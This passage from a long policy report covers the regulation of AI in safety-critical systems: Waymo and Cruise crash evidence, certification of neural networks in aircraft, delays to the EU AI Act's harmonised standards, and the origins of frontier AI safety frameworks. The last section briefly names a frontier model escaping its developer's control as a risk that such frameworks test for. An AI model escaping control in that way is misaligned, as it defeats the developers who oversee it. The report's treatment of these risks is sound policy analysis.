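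The baseline includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, as well as people in old cars without automatic brakes. The UN and British rules set a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver, who would crash less often than the average. Waymo's lead over the baseline is large enough that it might meet this standard too, but the study did not measure that.

Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo researchers on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Swiss Re has reason to be accurate, because insurers lose money when they misjudge such risks, as Hartford did with boilers, but Waymo helped to write the study. Abdel-Aty and Ding, at the University of Central Florida, compared individual crashes in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. They found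 that vehicles with automation were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most conditions, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. They had no mileage figures, and their data mixed driver-assistance systems with test cars, so the result is weak evidence about driverless taxis.

A good record on city streets may not carry over to new conditions. Waymo suspended its motorway service and recalled thousands of cars in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. Crash figures also leave out other kinds of harm, such as cars that block fire engines. Smart Cities Dive reports that some Waymo cars stopped and held up traffic during a blackout that knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights.

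Driverless taxis are existing practice and partly credible practice, by the definitions used for these cases. Several companies run them, and the Korea Herald reports that private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against federal reports, but they mostly rely on the company for the number of miles. They can check much less about most of its competitors. The House bill would help because it would create a national database of crashes and mileage, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*.

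### The Cruise accident

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, announced in April 2023 that its cars had had 54 per cent fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

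The car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of the way of traffic after a minor collision. Moving is sensible if another car has clipped the door, but the argument for it assumed that the car could tell what it had hit. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, because no part had broken. Cruise could not have found the hazard from its collision rate, because such an accident might not happen even once in several million miles.

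Lawyers hired by Cruise found that its staff had tried to show regulators the full video, which connection problems interrupted in some meetings, but had not told them about the dragging. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later paid a criminal fine for submitting a false report to NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

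The accident is evidence against trusting a company's own account, but also some evidence for crash reporting and permits. California could stop the cars within weeks, a power that a voluntary standard would not have given it.

### Who should judge a safety case

Critics say that a company writing its own safety case will look for evidence that it is right. Nancy Leveson, who compared boilers with software, has argued that this makes people overlook ways the system could fail. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. Existing practice can therefore mislead people who write safety cases, as it misled Brockton's boiler inspectors.

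Another gap in UL 4600 is that the author of the safety case decides what "safe" means, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, objected that the House bill did not require companies to submit their cases routinely to the government. In Britain, by contrast, an offshore operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts its case.

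Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the first criticism by asking for a stricter kind of case, in which reviewers look for objections that would defeat the argument and the author has to answer them. UL 4600's long lists of questions are also meant to make authors consider hazards they would otherwise ignore. Under the UN rule, authorities can audit the company and ask for demonstrations or more tests, and the company must keep checking its case against what happens on the road.

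Morrison prefers tests with a clear result, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its car complies. A test that requires the car to stop for a school bus would have been useful for Waymo, and it would be hard for a company to argue its way around. But a fixed set of tests covers only the situations somebody has thought of, and companies can tune their software to pass them. Before October 2023, few regulators would have thought to test what a car does when a pedestrian is trapped underneath it.

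Using both methods would cover some of the weaknesses of each, and China's draft appears to do this. The UN rule depends more on the people who read the safety cases. A country with few software specialists may struggle to find a weak step in an argument thousands of pages long, and under the 1958 treaty the other member countries would have to accept any approval it grants.

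## Machine learning in aircraft

Waymo carried passengers in driverless cars for several years before governments agreed on how a company should show that such cars are safe. An aircraft maker cannot do the same, because airlines may fly only aircraft that a regulator has certified, and the regulator must first accept the maker's method for showing that its software is safe. The current method does not work for neural networks. A new one would normally grow out of experience, but nobody can gain experience with neural networks in airline service until a regulator has accepted a method for them.

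### How regulators approve software

Nearly everyone who writes software for certified aircraft follows DO-178C, a standard published in December 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to comply with their rules. A firm may propose another method, but it then has to make the full case for it to the regulator.

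Engineers first give the software a design assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do. The levels run from A, where a fault could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a fault would not affect safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

At levels A to C, engineers write requirements for what the software must do, break them down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Reviewers check that every line of code traces back to a requirement, and programmers must remove or justify any line that doesn't.

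The tests also have to exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose an alarm sounds when the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. At level A, testers need at least three cases. In one, both conditions are true and the alarm sounds. In the other two, the alarm stays silent because one condition is false, a different one each time. Together, the three cases show that each condition affects the alarm on its own.

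DO-178 was close to a ratifying standard at first. Airliners started carrying digital computers in the 1970s, and in 1980 RTCA set up a committee to document software practices that would support certification. RTCA published a short, general first edition in 1982 and revised it in 1985, after firms had used it to get equipment approved. Two longer revisions followed.

Regulators could approve digital equipment before DO-178 existed because the law specified the result equipment had to achieve. It had to perform its intended function, and its failures had to be acceptable. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects the same rules to be adequate for learned components whose behaviour no longer changes after training. The law may therefore need little change, but engineers still lack an agreed way to comply with it.

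### The step that a neural network breaks

Suppose a camera finds the runway during an approach, and a computer tells the pilot how far the aircraft is to the left or right of it. Once the computer knows where the runway appears in the picture, it can calculate this distance with geometry. If the aircraft is 3,000 metres away and pointing in the runway's direction, and the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a runway 10 pixels off centre is 3,000 × 10 ÷ 2,000, or 15 metres, to one side. An engineer can write this calculation as a requirement, code it in a line or two and test it.

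Finding the runway in the picture is difficult for the same reason as detecting a hand near a robot. Engineers can state the requirement, for example that the software must mark the runway's corners to within two pixels, but they cannot break it down into low-level requirements. Instead, they train a network on labelled pictures, which produces thousands of numerical weights.

The FAA explains that a neural network's weights take the place of the low-level requirements, and nobody can trace them to the higher-level requirement the network is meant to meet. The code that multiplies and adds the weights is ordinary software, and engineers can check it against the definition of the network in the usual way.

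Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help either. In an ordinary program, this reveals untested branches. But every picture exercises practically the whole network, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

As with robots and cars, testing alone cannot show that a neural network is safe enough. For airliners, regulators want failures that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even a network that gets all of 10,000 independent test pictures right could get up to 3 in 10,000 wrong in use, which at ten pictures a second is about eleven wrong answers an hour. Scattered errors may be harmless, because the computer can ignore a runway that jumps sideways for a tenth of a second. But an unusual runway could fool the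 network for a whole approach, and the error rate does not separate the two cases.

### The documents meant to fill the gap

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society that publishes standards, formed a joint committee on machine learning. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) sets out where existing standards fall short. The committee is now drafting a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

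The draft shares its central idea, "learning assurance", with EASA. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. For a network, the drafters add another V, which turns the drawing into a W. For the runway example, engineers would first specify which runways, weather and light the pictures must cover. They would collect and label the pictures, set some aside, train the network on the rest and test it on the ones they set aside. Then they would convert the network to run on the aircraft's smaller computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs slightly.

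The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on how to handle levels A and B. For now, EASA also does not accept systems with learned components at levels A and B.

The regulators also object to the draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks it concentrates too much on how a firm develops a network. The FAA wants evidence about the finished network, such as the size of its errors and how much its answers change when the input changes slightly. EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support its own rules. If the two regulators require different evidence, manufacturers will have to do much of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think this would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would bear the cost, so they may be overstating the danger.

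EASA has published guidance in a series of concept papers since 2021. The papers classify systems by how much they leave to people, which is separate from how much harm a failure could do. At AI level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act.

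The documents had reached the following stages by autumn 2026:

| Document | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 | Frozen networks at design assurance levels C and D |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published March 2024 | AI levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Proposed June 2026 | Adds AI level 3 and networks trained by trial and error |
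| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed March 2026, replies pending | General requirements for AI levels 1 and 2 |
| FAA roadmap | Published July 2024 | A plan, with no approved method |

The target date for the standard has slipped from June 2026, given in the committee's August 2025 slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), to the end of the year, given in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which lists supporting documents for as late as June 2027. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA must also write a second proposal applying its general rules to particular areas of aviation. The FAA planned to draft AI policies in late 2024 and to write papers on particular uses in early 2026. On 28 September 2026 its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject, although the agency may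 have issued some earlier.

### Experimental aircraft, drones and the military

Practice can still form outside airline service. The FAA accepts more risk from some kinds of flying than from others, and encourages companies to gain experience where a failure would do the least harm.

Developers usually start with experimental aircraft. The FAA flight-tested a runway-finding network with Daedalean, a Swiss company, and published a report in 2022. Other companies have tested networks that detect obstacles or nearby aircraft. According to *Certifying the Future*, Evans's (2025) account of an industry panel, engineers at Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train their network. None of these flights meets the definition of existing practice used for these cases, because no paying customer depended on them.

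The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone even where a failure could make it lose control, so drone operators can use networks in real work fairly soon. But a network that avoids power lines at low altitude processes few scenes that resemble a runway three kilometres away, so its record would be weak evidence that a network is safe in an airliner.

Armed forces approve their own aircraft. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that machine-learning software had flown a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Military programmes may gain a lot of experience this way, but they publish little of it, so outsiders cannot check the results.

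### Special conditions and the first applicants

Regulators can also agree on a method with a single applicant. In the United States, an "issue paper" records how the FAA and a company have settled a technical question. If a design is too unusual for the existing rules, the FAA can write a "special condition", a rule for that design alone. EASA has similar tools.

Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slow conventional calculation. The network is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, operating limits, training data and test results. The company worked with the FAA for more than a year, and the agency approved the issue paper. A Collins engineer told the panel that the function was not new and that the aim was to test the certification path.

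The Collins case is a weak precedent for the runway system, for two reasons. DO-178C does not call for low-level requirements or a check of code coverage at level D, so Collins avoided the steps that don't work for a neural network. Its engineers could also compare the network with the conventional calculation on as many inputs as they liked. No formula gives the right answer for a picture of a runway, so people have to label every test picture.

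EASA's special condition for learned components, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, applies to small aircraft and relies on the first concept paper and DO-178C. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the earliest approvals to cover runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. Industry engineers expected the first approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA does not appear to have announced any. Its summary for Asian regulators, written for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026), lists concept papers, proposed rules and research but no approved product.

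Machine learning has already contributed to one established safety system. The FAA says the latest standards for collision-avoidance equipment use risk models that engineers developed with machine learning. The equipment looks up precomputed numbers in a table rather than running a neural network on board, so engineers can inspect and test the finished table before anyone flies with it.

### Backing a network with a conventional monitor

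A company can also have conventional software check a network's output and take over if something looks wrong, much as safety controllers do on factory robots. Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, relies on machine learning for only three functions: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. A Joby engineer told the panel that if one of these fails, the aircraft has to detect the failure, warn the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

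A monitor for cruising altitude is simple to build because it only has to reject heights at which the aircraft cannot fly safely. A monitor for the runway system needs an independent estimate of the aircraft's position. If the network puts the aircraft 5 metres left of the centreline and GPS puts it 40 metres left, the monitor can warn the pilot and ignore the camera. But if GPS is always available and accurate enough for this check, the aircraft hardly needs the camera. If the camera is there for when GPS fails, the monitor fails at the same time. The FAA asks more generally in its roadmap why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main system.

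There can be good reasons to use a neural network even when a safe backup exists, for instance that the backup wastes fuel. A monitor can also stop the aircraft from doing something dangerous, such as descending too steeply, even if the monitor cannot find the runway. But a monitor does not reduce the paperwork much, because EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

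### Whether the documents follow the projects

EASA's guidance came after trials but before any commercial use. The agency worked with Daedalean on visual landing guidance and then, from July 2020 to May 2021, on visual traffic detection. The W-shaped method comes from the report on the landing system, which EASA described as "a first major step" towards learning assurance. The first concept paper followed in 2021, and EASA then used it in its special condition, so a method that started with one company's prototypes became a requirement for later applicants.

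GSM's radio standard was also based on prototypes. But the GSM committee tested eight rival systems under the same conditions, while the Daedalean projects examined one developer's designs. Regulators could learn more by testing how well several companies' networks find the same runways in the same weather, and publishing the results.

ED-324 formally adopts some ordinary machine learning practices, such as keeping test data separate from training data. For aircraft, however, the standard is mostly being written ahead of practice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants the text to reflect "anticipated practices" and experience from research and certification projects. The committee has kept to what its members can agree on, much as the grid engineers did when they removed unfinished planning standards. This leaves a similar gap, since the first edition would not cover software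 that could land an airliner without a pilot's supervision.

The FAA plans to complete several projects, find what their issue papers have in common, and only then write general guidance. This is closer to the usual pattern, in which standards follow practice. But issue papers usually stay between the FAA and the applicant, so competitors cannot copy the method or check the evidence. A bill in Congress, aimed mainly at air taxis, would require the FAA, as far as practicable, to turn subjects that recur in issue papers into stable policy (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A Senate committee passed an amended version in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026).

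Both regulators are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm, so a mistake in the new methods should be easy to correct. Moving up to level A will be much harder. A hundred approved level D systems would show that companies can follow the procedure, but not that a network fails less than once in a billion hours. In 2024 the FAA thought that the United States and its partners might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years if the research was well focused.

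## The EU AI Act and its late standards

An aviation regulator can agree on a method with one company at a time because it approves every design itself. For most other products sold in the European Union, the maker checks its own product against the law, usually by relying on harmonised standards and sometimes with an outside body. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the same arrangement. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the AI standards to be ready by April 2025. By early December 2026 it had accepted one of them, and lawmakers had postponed the rules that the others are meant to explain.

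### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Before 1985, European governments tried to write the technical details of each product into law. They all had to agree, and a single directive could take ten years or more. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, the law sets only essential requirements, and harmonised standards supply the detail.

EU law requires, for example, that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off, be too big to swallow or inhale. The harmonised standard turns this into a test with a metal cylinder 31.7 millimetres across. If a part fits completely inside without being squashed, the toy fails. A factory worker can do the test in seconds and will get the same answer as an inspector in another country. The European drafters took the test from American regulators, who had used the same cylinder since 1980.

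The method suited products like these because engineers had mostly settled how to make and test them. National committees had long published standards for lifts, boilers and electrical appliances, and much of the European work was reconciling them. Lawmakers could leave the detail to the standards bodies with little risk that the standards would never be written.

Writing standards was still slow. The Commission puts the average time to write a European standard at about six years, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that would cut this to four years and let firms use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is finished. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the reforms.

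### The request and the missed deadlines

The AI standards cover what the Act calls high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as sorting job applications, grading exams or performing a safety function in the electricity supply. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, and are high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product.

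The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and allowed 23 months, about a third of the average time. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act then, and its final text appeared only in July 2024, nine months before the deadline. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and the committee missed the new deadline too.

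The drafts were far from ready in early 2025. That February, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The European Commission described the review a year later in a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The committee was also large. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports over 160 participants at the committee's meeting in Stavanger in May 2025. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* lists more than 300 experts from 24 countries, probably the whole committee, and over 1,000 specialists in national groups that follow the work.

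CEN and CENELEC then tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025 their Technical Board stopped registering new AI projects that did not serve the Commission's request, although it acknowledged that the market wanted some of them (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025). The following month the two bodies agreed that they could publish a draft straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. Commission officials were still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards at a meeting in Copenhagen that November. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes drafts at varying stages of maturity.

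The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards do not appear or are not good enough. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. Writing the specifications would have avoided the committee's negotiations, but Commission officials would have had no more working experience to draw on than the committee did.

### What existed in December 2026

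Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five main standards, with others on narrower subjects.

| Standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (EN 18286) | Published October 2026 and since cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | In development |
| Trustworthiness framework, which includes accuracy and robustness | In development |
| Cybersecurity | In development |
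| Conformity assessment framework | In development |
| Datasets, bias and computer vision | In development |

The statuses of the unfinished standards are from the Parliament's October briefing. On 2 December, *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, still described EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. EN 18286 took about 41 months from the request, longer than the Commission had planned but less time than standards usually take.

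The first standard to arrive, EN 18286, covers quality management, the area with the most established practice. A quality management system is a set of company procedures that determine, for example, who approves a change to a product and who deals with complaints. Firms have run such systems under ISO 9001 since 1987, and medical device makers have their own version. EN 18286 extends this to companies that sell high-risk AI, but a company can follow it without knowing how often its AI system makes mistakes.

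Even here, the committee could not simply adopt an existing text. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in 2023, unsuitable because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A firm could therefore manage risk well under the ISO definition, for instance by buying insurance, without making harm any less likely or severe.

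Europe has also adopted an international standard on managing data quality for machine learning, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. China led the work on the standard, and the Chinese market regulator announced the adoption in November 2026. The regulator expects the standard to be an important basis for assessing conformity with European requirements, but a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

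### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life, but the Act gives no numbers. The maker must state the level in the instructions. Systems should withstand errors and faults, for instance by having a backup.

The trade unions' example is a forklift truck with a camera that recognises people and brakes if the truck is about to hit one. Suppose it travels at 3 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs about 3.2 metres to stop. A mature standard would turn "appropriate" into a test that two laboratories could run with the same result. It might specify:

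- that the truck must recognise a person at least 4 metres away;
- which people and positions to test, including someone crouching or half hidden by a pallet;
- a pass mark, such as fewer than one miss in 1,000 approaches, with 95 per cent confidence;
- a limit on false alarms, since sudden braking can throw a load off the forks;
- what happens to these results when there is dust on the lens or low sun through a loading door, and what the truck must do when its camera can't see.

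To meet that pass mark, the maker would need about 3,000 approaches without a miss, or 30,000 if the standard required the same result separately in ten conditions. A truck with 40 such encounters a shift could still miss one person about every 25 shifts. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the driver would also fail to brake, and industry-wide figures for that do not seem to exist.

Engineers already have a test of this kind for driverless factory trucks. ISO 3691-4 uses two cylinders, one lying down and 20 centimetres in diameter, the other upright and 7 centimetres in diameter, which roughly represent a body and a leg. The truck must detect them and stop. The test works because a laser scanner detects any solid object, so a cylinder can stand in for a person. A network trained on pictures of people may ignore a cylinder, and reacting to one is little evidence that it would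 recognise a worker in a dark coat.

Much less is known about the European draft. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so the public normally first sees a text at the enquiry stage. The best published evidence is the Commission's review of February 2025, which criticised the level of detail across the drafts but did not single out the text on accuracy. The review's criteria indicate that a finished text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests must be reproducible, and that its requirements should concern the product rather than the maker's competence or resources. A clause telling the maker to choose suitable measures and justify them would probably fail the first criterion.

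The drafters have a harder task than the toy committee because one framework has to cover exam grading, job applications and electricity supply, and no single error rate could suit them all. A general standard can specify how to choose a measure, build a test set and report uncertainty. The thresholds for passing will probably have to come from standards for particular products, and people who have used those products would have to supply the evidence.

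### The Omnibus moves the dates

High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. On 29 May 2026 Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

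The delay is officially meant to allow time for standards and other support, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Parliament's briefing also mentions slow progress in setting up national authorities. Firms had reason to complain about the original date, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes as unrealistic for many of them without finished standards and guidance.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than certain dates. Parliament and the Council made those latest dates the fixed start dates instead. In the early 1960s California had tied its exhaust rules to the availability of control devices, which gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about what they could do. The AI industry supplies many of the experts on the standards committee, so a start date that depended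 on their work would have created a similar temptation.

The delay also gives companies more time to install systems that will stay outside the Act's high-risk rules. Those rules start in December 2027 and will apply to systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly.

### Machinery moves to its own law

The Omnibus also took machinery, which includes factory robots, out of the part of the Act that applies directly to products. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the EU's Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which it writes itself and which Parliament or the Council can veto. A similar arrangement already applied to cars, aircraft and trains, whose makers must meet AI requirements set through the laws for those products.

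| System | Where the AI requirements come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety functions in electricity supply | AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, toys and medical devices | AI Act directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including factory robots | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it | By August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and trains | The laws for those products | No single date |

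In an article in Social Europe, the trade unions object that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's binding rules on data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. If the forklift's camera fails to recognise a worker, there may be no record to show whether the sensor, the training data or the software was at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't require. The unions also blame lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

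Supporters of the change reply that it avoids duplicate rules. A robot maker would otherwise have to satisfy two laws for the same safety function, with separate requirements and paperwork. The unions answer that the AI Act already let manufacturers combine the checks.

The Machinery Regulation, which dates from 2023 and is due to apply from January 2027, has more specific requirements than the unions' account suggests. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and space. Makers must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety decisions. But engineers and lawyers disagree on whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before sale, as most makers' networks would.

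The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for all products until August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed under the Act. Workers therefore lose protection through the move itself only if the Commission finishes the delegated act late or leaves something out, and both are possible. The Commission must also finish well before the deadline if a committee is to write machinery standards based on the delegated act, and the first AI standard took 41 months.

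The definition of a safety component may matter more than the choice of law. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission counted any AI system that is intended to perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that saves fuel in a gas heater, which counts because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Under the guidelines, a high-risk product stays high-risk even if its maker follows harmonised standards and does its own checks. The unions fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition and that systems such as the forklift's brakes will fall outside it.

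### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the standards were being written. She opened an inquiry that September (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025). The group believes a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the committee's minutes and working documents and name the experts' employers, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

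The legal argument rests on two judgments. In 2016, in a dispute about defective building stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission had to release harmonised standards, including three on toys, because people have a right to read the law. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the drafting should be open too. The Commission replies that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

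On accountability, the Commission pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that member states and Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission cites it. Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not draft. On openness, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cited the standards bodies' code of conduct, which includes transparency. The code also commits participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent when they pass on information from outside the official minutes.

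Outsiders cannot easily check who wrote what. The Commission has no official figures on whom the experts represent. It relies on a 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The independents may well include consultants, and the complaint was partly about consultants' clients. But small firms and consumers are represented. A body for small businesses chairs the group that drafted EN 18286, and the EU pays for consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standards work.

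In April 2026 Anjinho acknowledged the Commission's cooperation but asked for a meeting about its legal powers to make the standards bodies more open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in how those bodies develop the AI standards, though she cannot force it to comply (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

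Openness also affects how much people can trust the standards. When Hartford wrote its boiler specifications, customers knew they came from an insurer with money at stake. If a clause on accuracy records one company's method, outsiders need to know which company it was and whether anyone else has used the method.

### Whether the missing practice or the date mattered more

The simplest explanation for the delay is that committees cannot write standards for things nobody yet does reliably. The order in which the standards arrived fits this explanation, as does the contrast with the North American grid. Engineers there turned their operating policies into enforceable rules in about seven months because companies had followed them for decades.

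But the missed deadlines are only limited evidence that the committee lacked working practice to draw on. With 23 months allowed, standards for a settled subject would probably have been late too. The committee also had the final law for only nine of those months and had to satisfy hundreds of experts. The Commission's complaint about detail is better evidence, because a committee with plenty of working practice would already have had the details.

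The opposite reading is that firms and committees began serious work only because the law set a date. European experts formed their committee within weeks of the Commission's proposal, and the Technical Board later set aside other AI projects to finish those the law needed. Removing the date would remove that pressure. On this reading, the postponement rewards the firms that waited. The appeals court warned in 1973 that relaxing the exhaust limits late would similarly hurt whichever carmaker had prepared best.

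The date was not the only reason people began writing AI standards. ISO and IEC set up an AI committee in 2017, before the EU proposed any AI law, and it produced ISO/IEC 42001 before the Act was final. But the law clearly changed the kind of standard being written. Without it, European experts might well have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which covers risk to the organisation, and had less reason to write tests for harm to other people.

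The AI Act also put less pressure on engineers than the American exhaust law did. Congress required a cut of at least 90 per cent, and the EPA turned this into limits that carmakers could test a design against. The AI Act set a date but described the required performance only as "appropriate", and left the committee to define what that meant. A firm starting early on its forklift camera could collect test data, but it could not know what result would be enough. For general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026 and instead pointed firms to a code of practice.

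The lack of working practice probably explains more of the delay in the accuracy standard than the loss of pressure does, since the committee missed both deadlines before the duties were postponed. The EU still has reason to keep the dates, because the duty to state a system's accuracy could produce some of the missing experience if makers measured it in similar ways and outsiders could compare the results. If the finished standard lets each company choose its own measures, as UL 4600 does for driverless cars, the EU will have no common test for the forklift.

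## Frontier AI safety frameworks that became law

Europe's standards committee took 41 months to produce its first AI standard. California regulated the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, more quickly because it let their developers supply most of the content of the rules. Several companies had already published their own safety policies, and in September 2025, when the oldest of these was two years old, the state required large developers to write and follow such a policy. These models are software rather than machines, but their regulation is the fastest recent example of law adopting company practice.

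### What a framework contains

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The usual concerns are that a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, be used for hacking, or escape its developer's control.

Most frameworks depend on thresholds. Suppose a company decides that a model able to solve 50 of its 100 hacking problems needs extra protection. A model that solves 40 can go on sale with the usual safeguards. If further training raises its score to 55, then before selling the new version the company must limit who can use its hacking ability and guard its trained weights more closely, since anyone who steals the weights can run a copy. The company chooses the problems, the threshold and the safeguards.

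### From company policy to European code

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI published a draft framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

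Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. About a dozen companies had published a framework by spring 2025.

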